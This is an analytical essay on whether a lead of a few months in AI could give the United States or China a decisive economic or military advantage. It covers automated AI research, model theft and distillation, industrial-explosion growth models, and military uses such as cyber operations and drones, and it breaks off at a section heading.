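Most of the evidence on AI doing AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this is a poor measure of research because longer code isn't necessarily better. Comparing research decisions is more informative, and there Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers' choices half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. An outside survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of such gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. Models also beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they still fail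 most complex debugging problems.

Expert opinion doesn't settle whether a lead of a few months would widen or close. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers are divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. In a 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since an AI could build its successor without progress accelerating much.

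Ord warns that a few years of data on the feedback loop can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, because weak feedback could strengthen later and strong feedback could hit a ceiling. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly they complete each cycle.

### What six months could be worth

A lead can become much more valuable even without a self-sustaining acceleration. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, even if compute stops growing and AI does not improve its own software. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research would bring a decade of progress every year.

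Suppose the leader automates its research in month 0 and then works ten times faster. The follower, six months behind, continues at the ordinary pace until it automates in month 6, and then it also works ten times faster. Assume also that progress stalls for everyone after the equivalent of ten years of ordinary-pace research beyond the leader's starting point. The table gives each side's progress in years of research at the ordinary pace.

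| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In this example, the follower reaches every level exactly six months after the leader, but the leader's advantage depends on how much progress it makes in those six months. If software efficiency triples in an ordinary year, half a year's progress makes the leader's software 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. If the leader makes five years' progress in six months, its software becomes 243 times as efficient. Once the leader's progress stalls, the follower catches up within six months. The leader is more than two and a half years of ordinary progress ahead for only about a year, so it would have to gain something lasting in that time.

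The example favors the follower by assuming that both sides speed up equally. If the follower had fewer chips and could only work five times faster, it would need two years after automating to reach the ceiling. It would arrive in month 30, 18 months after the leader, so the lead time would have tripled.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, have debated how much a stall would help the follower. If progress ran at a hundred times the ordinary pace, Kokotajlo argues, a six-month lead would be worth fifty years. He thinks that would be decisive even for a small country, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson accepts that the gap could be enormous. He estimates that in a software explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, six months might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter.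 But he argues that once the explosion stalls, the follower will soon have AI that is about as good. If building an economy of robots and automated factories then takes many years, the follower has time to catch up.

Kokotajlo concedes that a trailing country might nearly catch up if the software explosion ended before industrial growth began. He expects the growth to begin first, so that the follower would get its superintelligence too late. Davidson agrees that growth this early would keep the follower from catching up, and differs mainly in being less confident that factories and robots could multiply so fast.

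Davidson also suggests that the leader could use its temporary superiority to sabotage the follower's AI project, and so keep its monopoly for years instead of months. The table assumes that the leader lets the follower keep working, but a leader that understood the table would have a strong reason to interfere.

### Learning from the leader

In practice, the follower can learn a good deal from what the leader publishes and sells, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that it makes every discovery for itself. A paper may explain a method in full, and even a product launch shows rivals that something is possible and worth attempting. Davidson suspects that selling and publicising o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, did more to spread the idea than spies or hackers did.

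A rival gains more from open-weight models, because it can study them and train them further without repeating the original training. However, American companies keep their most capable models closed, so a Chinese company that relied on American open weights would always start from an older system. American companies can also download Chinese open-weight models and read how their developers made them.

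Distillation lets a follower learn from a closed model. The follower sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error, and it needs only the access that any customer can buy. American companies allege that Chinese laboratories have done this. If so, China's closeness to the frontier may depend partly on continued access to American models, though the public evidence doesn't show how much. Chinese models do better on public tests than on private ones. This might be because distillation passes on familiar skills better than general ability, but preparing for the public tests would produce the same pattern.

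A leader can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding a model's reasoning. It can prevent distillation altogether by keeping the model in house. The leader would be tempted to do this during an intelligence explosion, when the most valuable use of a new model might be to build the next one. The follower would then be learning from products that were several generations out of date.

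However, a company that withholds its best AI gives up some revenue. In the fuller model that Cunningham and colleagues present, revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data, which in turn improve the AI. Davidson thinks companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to sell abroad, because advanced AI is worth more when it can work with other countries' labour and machinery. Keeping the technology at home would probably take a deliberate government effort and reduce the companies' profits.

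Kokotajlo replies that having the leader's products would not help a follower much if the leader were moving a hundred times faster. Human engineers would still need months or years to take a product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson questions why copying should speed up less than invention, given that people copying a product start with more clues. Copying could speed up as much as invention if both sides have similar AI systems. But if the follower's AI is six months behind in a very fast intelligence explosion, it may be too weak to keep up even with the finished product to study.

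### Stealing the model

Theft could close the gap at once. A company stores a model's weights, the numbers set during training, as files. A thief who copies those files and has the software to run them gets the trained model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner's fear that China could steal finished systems from American labs is therefore a serious objection to any argument that relies on a lead of a few months.

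Still, a stolen model is less useful to a side with fewer chips. The number of copies a country can run depends on its compute, so a leader with five times as much compute can run five times as many AI researchers of the same quality. The thief also gets the results of past experiments but cannot run as many new ones. And if the best algorithms work mainly at large scale, as Gundlach's results suggest, the thief cannot make full use of those either.

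Five times as many researchers would not make progress five times as fast, because some would duplicate one another's work. Economists often represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, five times as many researchers would make progress about 2.2 times as fast. In month 6, the follower in the table is five years' progress behind. If it steals the leader's model then, the gap falls to zero. But if the leader continues at ten times the ordinary pace and the follower at only about 4.5 times, the leader is nearly three years ahead again by month 12. The follower would have to keep stealing to keep up. A single theft shortly before progress stalled would be much more useful, because the leader would have no time to pull away again.

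Repeated theft may become harder as AI takes over the research. Today many employees understand a laboratory's methods, and any of them could talk, change jobs or work for a foreign government. Kokotajlo argues that in an automated laboratory almost no humans would know the important secrets. A foreign government cannot place a human spy among AIs doing research in a data centre, and he thinks the leader could prevent leaks by its AIs far more easily than leaks by an industry full of people. He also expects a more advanced AI to be better at defending its network than a less advanced one is at breaking in.

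Davidson agrees that espionage and hacking would decline, but he thinks they account for only a small part of how technology spreads. Automation would also leave some human risk, because people would still administer the computers and guard the buildings, and one person with the right access could copy the weights without understanding the research. Kokotajlo's argument is also weakest at the beginning, when AI can do most of the research but the people who used to do it still know how it works. A government that expected to be shut out later would have a strong reason to steal as much as it could in those months.

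## Could the leader's economy outgrow its rival's?

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how quickly factories and robots could multiply. That speed determines whether a lead in AI would become a lead in physical output. A country that builds extra machines today soon runs out of people to operate them. If AI and robots could do that work, machines could produce both more machines and the labour to run them, and an economy that now takes decades to double might double in a year or two. Writers on the subject call this an industrial explosion.

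### From human workers to factories that build factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect rapid industrial growth to begin with AI directing human workers. Manual workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would tell each of them how to do the job better while it reorganised the factory around them. They estimate that this could double what each worker produces, that better-run firms could triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, for a gain of roughly tenfold. That is probably too high for the early years because it leaves out the extra materials and machines needed. Assembling ten times as many cars, for example, takes about ten times as much steel.

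Robots would then replace the human workers. A network of mines, power stations and factories would together make all of its own parts, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling after full automation would take about one year, although an appendix to their paper says "a few years". Part of their evidence is that American manufacturers in 2022 produced value equal to about half that of their buildings and equipment, which suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in two years. Running day and night under better management might cut that to one year.

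In the last stage, atomic-scale machines would build larger things. Nobody has made such machines, so the paper uses biology to estimate how fast growth could get. A rat population can double in about six weeks and a fruit fly population in days.

Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later and go more slowly than the acceleration of AI research. A company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but it would need years to build the first million robots.

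### Binder's calculation

The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using existing American production methods could double its output about once a year.

Binder uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, the latest available, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. He replaces the workers in these tables with robots and computers, at an estimated cost, and asks how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

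With a single product the sum is easy. Suppose that a dollar's worth of machinery makes 80 cents' worth of new machinery a year, after paying for materials and energy, and that 10 cents' worth wears out. The stock then grows at a rate of 0.7 a year, which with continuous compounding doubles it in about twelve months. For many industries at once, Binder uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. If x lists the output of every industry, then

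x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need in order to grow at the rate g. The answer is the g at which some mix of industries satisfies the equation with nothing left over.

The table shows how the result changes as Binder's technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) adds costs. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it and assumes that factories run around the clock except during maintenance.

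| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption by households | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots hardly matters. Binder assumes $30,000 each, and at that price a robot that replaced round-the-clock labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Consumption matters much more, but two governments in a race might hold it down.

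These rates assume no new technology. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* keeps that assumption but chooses known methods that suit cheap labour, such as flimsier machines and production techniques from as far back as 1947, which needed more workers and less equipment. This shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months, before allowing for consumption.

However, no existing economy could start at such speeds. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the United States now. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the changeover, using energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. With plausible construction delays and saving rates, energy production first doubles in four to five years, then doubles again in a little over two.

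A lead of only months gives a country little economic advantage while growth is slow. If output takes 52 months to double, a country that automates eight months before its rival has an economy only 11% larger at any point during that first doubling. Binder's figure of four times the production for a two-year head start holds only once output doubles every year.

All of this depends on AI that can do any human job, in a factory as well as at a desk. Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and the person who cross-posted the interview to an online forum commented that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but tells us very little about how likely it is. That seems right. Binder himself writes that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that this forecast may be correct.

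### Why acceleration matters

A head start in industry, like one in AI research, is a bigger advantage if growth accelerates. Suppose two economies are equal, but the follower begins its industrial explosion a year after the leader. If output in both grows at a steady rate of one doubling a year, the leader is twice as large when the follower begins. The absolute gap then widens, but the follower still has half as many factories, ships or missiles as the leader for as long as the doublings continue.

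If the leader's economy doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, it grows 8-fold in 21 months. At that point the follower, a year behind, is nine months into its own first doubling and has grown about 1.7-fold, so the leader's economy is almost five times as large. The follower will reach 8-fold growth a year later, but by then the leader may be far ahead.

This example is at the fast end of what Davidson and Hadshar expect, because the pace of growth doubles after the number of robots has doubled only once. They estimate that it would take one to five doublings, based on how production in other industries has become cheaper as manufacturers made more, which is the usual pattern. If it took three, as in the economy as a whole, the leader would need four years to become four times as large as the follower.

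*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, explains when growth would accelerate. Suppose that doubling every input, including robot labour, multiplies output by 2^d. If d is 1, growth settles at a constant rate, as in Binder's case, because he holds technology fixed. If d is above 1, because a larger economy also discovers better methods, each doubling takes less time than the last. The review concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

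### Davidson's two arguments

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson asks whether accelerating growth could give one country a decisive advantage without a war. He calls his conclusions speculative and lightly held.

In his main argument, a country's growth rate rises with the size of its economy. Its output after time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is the same for every country. Suppose that one country starts out twice as large as another. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only about 1.8-fold, and the ratio between them has gone from 2 to 11. Like the simple formula for AI research, this one breaks down once growth runs into some limit.

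Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had the same AI, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with partners. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share by having the AI first. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

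The White House has made the same comparison. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) is named after the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and asks whether AI could cause a second divergence. But the paper excludes AGI. Most of the forecasts it collects assume that people still do part of the work, and they range from a GDP gain of about 1% to one of 45%. An extra 7% over ten years, Goldman Sachs's global forecast, would barely change the balance between the United States and China. The exception is a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year. At that rate it doubles in under two years, which is close to Binder's result with household consumption included.

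Some of the history is less encouraging for a leader. Britain led in both manufacturing and invention but could not keep its methods to itself. The United States and Germany industrialised even though Britain restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of textile machinery into the nineteenth century.

Davidson thinks diffusion is the strongest objection to his argument, because the leader's companies would gain so much by selling abroad. In his example, American AI tells German workers how to build robots with German machines, and the robots end up in Germany.

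Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted a temporary loss, acted as one and worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would do so. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies, which already have over half of world output, form a bloc and extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members might worry that some of them would later outgrow the others, though Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together.

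His other argument is about unclaimed resources, mainly in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that took over the rest of the solar system would have an enormous economic advantage. This could make a temporary lead permanent, since a country that had reached 90% of world output by other means could claim 90% of the solar system before its rivals caught up. But it does not explain how a country gets ahead to begin with, because one with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the new resources.

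A contest between two countries is in one way easier to win than the one Davidson considers, because the leader needs to outgrow only its rival and the rival's trading partners. The American bloc he describes might meet the size condition against China from the start, but it would still have to keep its technology out of China while spreading it among dozens of allied economies.

### Bottlenecks and embargoes

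An industrial explosion needs every essential input to grow. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of essential tasks, so even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total production finite. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That works for tasks most people can learn, but it is less convincing when the scarce input is a machine that only one company knows how to make.

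Energy is the slowest of the large inputs to expand. Binder calculates that quadrupling the economy's stock of buildings and machines would use up most of the world's remaining oil. An economy that switched entirely to solar power and batteries would double in about 18 months, instead of 11 with cheap fossil fuels. His solar figure assumes four hours of storage, which he agrees is not enough, so the real doubling time would be longer.

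Common minerals are a smaller problem, since mining is only about 1% of output. As the best deposits run out, copper and nickel mines might need two or three times as much equipment per tonne, but that hardly changes the growth rate. Obscure minerals that come from very few places are a greater risk. The Council of Economic Advisers reports an estimate that by 2030 data centres alone could need more than 10% of today's supply of gallium, a metal used in chips. A gallium shortage would not be visible in an industry table that combines gallium with dozens of other metals.

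Construction time gets harder to shorten as growth speeds up. When output doubles in ten months, a factory that takes two years to build ties up materials that could have more than doubled in the meantime. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder's fastest estimates assume that builders match the best times on record and spend no time on permits.

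The most contested bottleneck is chipmaking. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be impossible with present technology, however much investors spent, because the industry is so complex and its lead times are so long. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. He allowed that one of his larger sectors might contain a hidden bottleneck, a possibility he hadn't investigated in detail. The reader's worry seems reasonable to me for the first few doublings, when the world still depends on the Dutch company ASML for its most advanced chip-printing machines.

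Binder's main calculation also treats the economy as closed, able to make everything it needs, and his model of the changeover assumes that existing trade continues. Both assumptions could fail in a conflict between the United States and China. Davidson accepts that no country can currently make chips alone. He imagines a sudden end to trade cutting every country's output to a third, and he expects the leader to recover quickly. If output doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months. But he assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If the leader lost two-thirds and the rival lost one-third, the rival's size relative to the leader would double.

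An embargo would do the most damage at the beginning, before the leader had built its own refineries and parts factories. China has already used this kind of pressure by banning gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, though it suspended the ban the following November. The United States and its allies could retaliate by cutting off chips, chipmaking machines and access to AI. If China is well short of full automation, the American embargo would probably be stronger, because it could prevent China's industrial explosion from starting, while China's embargo would slow one that had already begun. A leader could also decouple gradually, as Davidson suggests, but that would use up part of its head start.

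### If the leader in AI is not the leader in industry

The United States leads in AI, but China has far more industry. China accounts for about 28% of world manufacturing by value, and the United States for about 17%. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54% of the world total, and American factories about 34,000. China built more than half of the world's commercial shipping tonnage that year, and the United States about 0.1%. Chinese companies make an estimated 70% to 80% of commercial drones, though this excludes large military drones, in which American companies are strong. The International Energy Agency found in 2025 that China was the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals it studied, with an average share of around 70%.

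China's manufacturing sector is 1.65 times as large as America's. If both doubled every year, China's would be about nine months ahead, which is about as long as China's lag in AI on the hardest tests. If the first doubling took 52 months, China's lead would be more than three years. So if both countries automated fully, the United States only months before China, China could well have the larger industrial economy throughout.

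China's starting mix of industries is also better suited to rapid growth. China makes more than half of the world's steel, while the United States makes about 4%. Binder could not find reliable data tables for China, but he expects that its economy could grow somewhat faster than America's because its methods use more labour and less equipment. China's government can raise investment too. In Binder's model with half-year construction delays, raising the share of output invested from 30% to 50% makes the first doubling happen about a year sooner. The stage in which AI directs human workers also favours the country with more factories and more people who know how to run them. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance.

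China's larger industrial base might not be enough for it to outgrow the United States, because an industrial explosion also requires AI good enough to replace workers. Until China had such AI, its base would grow at something like the present rate. If the American lead in AI widened from months to the equivalent of years, as it might in an intelligence explosion, American companies could also design better robots and factories before China had automated its existing ones. China would also be competing with American allies. Japan and South Korea build most of the ships that China doesn't, and Germany and Japan are major producers of machine tools. An American-led bloc could use its AI in those countries' factories, although it would then face the diffusion that Davidson describes.

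The number of chips needed might determine which of these arguments is right. Binder assumes that one server with eight AI chips can do the thinking of about 130 workers. Replacing 100 million workers would then take roughly six million chips, which China could probably assemble over several years even under export controls. But this figure relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred in either direction. If AI workers needed a hundred times as much compute, China would need 600 million chips, and its factories would be of little use without them. Chip controls could therefore matter even more for industry than they do for AI research, or they could hardly affect industry at all.

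The industrial step is therefore easier for China than for the United States. If China took the lead in AI, it would already have the factories, refineries and shipyards to use that lead, whereas the United States would first have to build them or borrow its allies'. If industrial growth makes a lead decisive, a narrow Chinese lead would be more likely to become decisive than a narrow American one.

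## How would better AI become military superiority?

More factories and faster research would help a country win a war only after it turned them into armed forces that could beat an opponent's. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes argues that this would not happen automatically. A state with AGI would have to find valuable tasks that the AI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and turning the technology into power might sometimes be unworkable.

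Stokes names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, AI that its developers cannot control, and the political effects that follow. Only one of the five is directly military, and losing control of the AI could leave its owner weaker. He also distinguishes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. A military advantage would presumably be largest while only one state has AGI, so it matters whether that phase would last long enough for the leader to build new military capabilities. Stokes advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which suggests he thinks the state that comes second could still catch up.

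Mitre (2025) distinguishes two kinds of military change in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, personal testimony drawn from his work at the research organisation RAND. A "wonder weapon" is a capability that emerges suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. A "systemic shift" happens as many militaries adopt AI, and changes broader contests, such as that between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones. Being first matters most for a wonder weapon. In a systemic shift, Mitre says, states that adopt a technology well have historically done better than those that invent it, so a country could reach superintelligence first and still do badly.

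### Cyber operations

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack that exploits so many flaws in the enemy's defences that the enemy cannot retaliate in kind. The AI would have to find unknown flaws, move through networks unnoticed and keep its access until the attack. Besides the AI, the attacker needs computers and a way into the target's systems but no new factories, so hacking is the most likely way for a lead of only a few months to matter.

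Past cyberattacks have achieved much less. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that people have long called cyber weapons strategic, but attackers have almost always used them tactically. Attackers could not confidently predict the effects, had to work around complicated secrecy rules, and never had enough experts. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. That could be a very large change. Mitre asks senators to imagine a laboratory with the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as today's top 1%.

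However, a million programmers would not solve the problem of predicting a cyberattack's effects. A commander whose invasion depends on the enemy's radar failing has to know that it will fail on the right night and stay off long enough. The attacker cannot rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and the defender will start repairs at once. A cyberattack on a great power would therefore probably need conventional forces ready to exploit it.

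The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that AGI could leave an enemy defenceless. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he points out that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but never disabled the country. He adds that an AI has no reliable way to cross an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. The Russian example is the weaker of the two arguments, because it shows the limits of human hackers, and AI might remove some of those limits. The Stuxnet malware did cross an air gap to damage Iranian centrifuges, but a disarming attack would have to reach a great many targets instead of one.

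In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon takes the danger more seriously if only one side has the AI. A state that could fix the security flaws in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications and targeting would gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least in the short run. If both sides had similar AI, neither could be sure that its own systems would work, which Fearon thinks might mildly discourage them from starting a war.

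The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer described. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on an undefended company network, the leading American models completed most of the steps. In September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The 2025 version of its safety framework reserved that level for models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Both results suggest that AI can increasingly do work that used to require scarce specialists. But OpenAI rated its own model, and neither result shows that an attacker could disable a military that expects intruders, isolates its weapons and practises working without its networks. Chinese models were only months behind on cyber tests, so an American advantage might be brief.

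### Large numbers of autonomous weapons

An autonomous drone must navigate, recognise targets and coordinate with other drones even when the enemy jams its radio. Fielding these drones also requires the industrial capacity to make airframes, motors and explosives and move them within range.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January 2026 RAND study by Burdette and colleagues, examines the choice between quantity and quality. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, 950 simpler drones beat 300 superb autonomous jets in one of the study's models, even though each jet can kill nine drones for every jet lost.

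The result fits a formula that the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed at the time of the First World War. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, the strength of a force is

quality × (number)².

The jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones have 1 × 950² = 902,500. About 300 drones would survive. By this formula, a weapon nine times as good makes up for only a threefold disadvantage in numbers.

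The formula assumes that the drones can all join the fight at once. If the aircraft met in a series of duels, strength would be quality times number, without the square, and the jets would destroy all 950 drones while losing about 106 of their own. Jets with longer-range missiles might fight in a way closer to a series of duels. Distance also favours the jets in the Pacific, because small drones need a ship or an island base nearby.

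The leader in frontier AI might not have the better drones. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small, specialised model that helps a drone hit its target can matter more in war than a far more powerful general one. The side that can reliably destroy million-dollar weapons with thousand-dollar ones gains the advantage. Scharre (2026) expects drones and AI to spread too widely to give the United States the kind of lead it once had in stealth and precision weapons, and he says it first experienced this in the war with Iran. A military with better weapons can also run out of them, and that war used up many American munitions, including high-end missile interceptors, according to CNAS's 2026 report on munitions procurement.

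*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view that AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance, because strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. But in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to supply millions of interceptors and billions of drones, giving the leader both quality and quantity. That is possible if industry grows very fast. A leader only months ahead, however, would have to fight mostly with weapons from the factories it already had, and China has more factories.

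Even a large advantage in drones might not help the leader conquer anything. Fearon guesses that better targeting will favour defenders, because attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground. Weisiger agrees, and notes that both sides in Ukraine answered drones with countermeasures ranging from jammers to simple nets. Any system that worked well became the other side's main target, so an army of AI-controlled weapons would need constant resupply.

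### Intelligence and command

AI could also make existing weapons more effective. It would combine satellite images, intercepted signals and drone footage, find targets in them, and recommend which forces should strike. This requires sensors, communications that survive an attack, weapons within range, and officers who trust the recommendations.

Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that the network connecting weapons is becoming more decisive than any single missile or drone, because the side that makes sense of information faster can act before its enemy adapts. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, claims that a force able to change its tactics overnight will crush one stuck in a procurement cycle of several years. If they are right, a lead in AI could have military effects quickly, since a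 software update can reach thousands of weapons at once.

Intelligence is of limited use against an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in private. No AI, however intelligent, could work out the result before the order goes out. Weisiger describes Germany's conquest of France in 1940 as a gamble that succeeded, but French and British generals could have cut off the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI might pick the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

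The coin toss keeps a plan unpredictable only until the troops start to move. After that, the contest is between hiding and finding, another of the four contests in the RAND study. Better sensors help the finder, decoys and false signals help the hider, and AI can improve both. Burdette and his colleagues suggest that the US military use AI to field forces in larger numbers, deceive the enemy, withstand cyberattacks and support "mission command", in which junior officers act on their own judgement. Most of these uses would help a force that expects to lose its communications, and a weaker side could adopt many of them too.

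Both militaries already use AI or are buying it. American officers said in 2024 that software had helped them narrow down targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Chinese procurement documents show interest in drone swarms, robot dogs and software that speeds up commanders' decisions. All this is weak evidence about who would win a war over Taiwan. The American strikes show that AI can work in combat, but the opponents there could not shoot down satellites or bomb the bases behind the front. The Chinese documents show what the armed forces want, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. Weisiger also thinks many of the benefits of speed will come well before AGI, in which case both countries may have them before either reaches superintelligence.

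### From design to fielded force

Weapons research is the route that could bring the most surprises. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz imagines AGI as 10,000 Einsteins who never get tired, and suggests they might discover materials that make aircraft harder to detect by radar, or batteries that make directed-energy weapons practical. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that trying ten thousand solutions to a difficult scientific problem has almost always cost too much, and suggests that such limits may soon disappear. This is most plausible where a computer can check the solutions. If each one needs a physical test, somebody still has to build and run ten thousand tests.

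Turning a finished design into a usable weapon also takes a long time. The F-35 fighter is an extreme but well-documented example. Several of its stages overlapped, so the durations in the table do not add up to the total time.

| Stage | Dates | Length | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing prototypes | 1996–2001 | 5 years | Most of the design, less of the building |
| Detailed design and first flight | 2001–2006 | 5 years | Design and software |
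| Development flight tests | 2006–2018 | 11 years | Analysis, software fixes and some flights |
| First production order to first delivery | 2007–2011 | 4 years | Planning, and assembly if robots improve |
| Preparing the first combat squadron | 2012–2015 | 3 years | Lessons, manuals and simulator practice |
| Realistic combat trials | 2018–2023 | 5 years | Building simulators and analysing results |

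The Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready in July 2015, almost fourteen years after Lockheed Martin won the contract. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024, partly because engineers had to build a simulator and check it against real flights. They needed the simulator because test ranges could not reproduce the dense air defences of a modern enemy. AI could write such a simulator faster, but it would still need data from the aircraft and good intelligence about enemy radars.

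Suppose, for illustration, that two-thirds of those fourteen years went on work that AI could do ten times faster, and that the rest could not go any faster. The programme would then take

14 × (2/3 ÷ 10 + 1/3) ≈ 5.6 years.

Research would be ten times as fast, but new aircraft would arrive only two and a half times as fast. Governments can also cut delays without AI by accepting more risk and lower-quality paperwork, as they do in wartime.

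Militaries can field simple weapons much faster. American forces in the Middle East had LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone, by December 2025, about five months after the Pentagon first showed it in public, helped by the fact that its makers had modelled it on Iran's Shahed drone. A leader with only a few months' advantage could field mostly simple weapons in time, and a rival can copy those. Software is the main exception, since the leader can keep it secret.

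A lead in design can survive a long delay in fielding. If both sides needed five years to turn a design into a weapon, a leader that was six months ahead in design would still be six months ahead in the field. But the follower would have those five years to steal or reverse-engineer the design and prepare countermeasures. The leader would also have to decide when to stop improving the design and start production. If it started early, its own researchers would soon make the weapon obsolete, but waiting would use up part of its lead.

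New weapons also require people to fight differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, breaks a military revolution into technological change, new military systems, new ways of operating and changes in organisation. AI can supply the new technology and help with the systems, but the other two depend largely on officers and institutions. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, assumes that militaries will need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. He suggests that China might be content to let the US reach AGI first if it expected to be better at using it. Ding's historical work, cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), supports such a strategy. He finds that past technological revolutions shifted power towards the countries that spread a technology through their economies, regardless of who pioneered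 it.

Those precedents all involve human soldiers and workers, who learn slowly. A mostly robotic force could learn a new tactic overnight, which would remove much of the delay from training and doctrine. Commanders would still have to trust such a force with their country's defence before it had fought a war.

### Would it be 1991 again?

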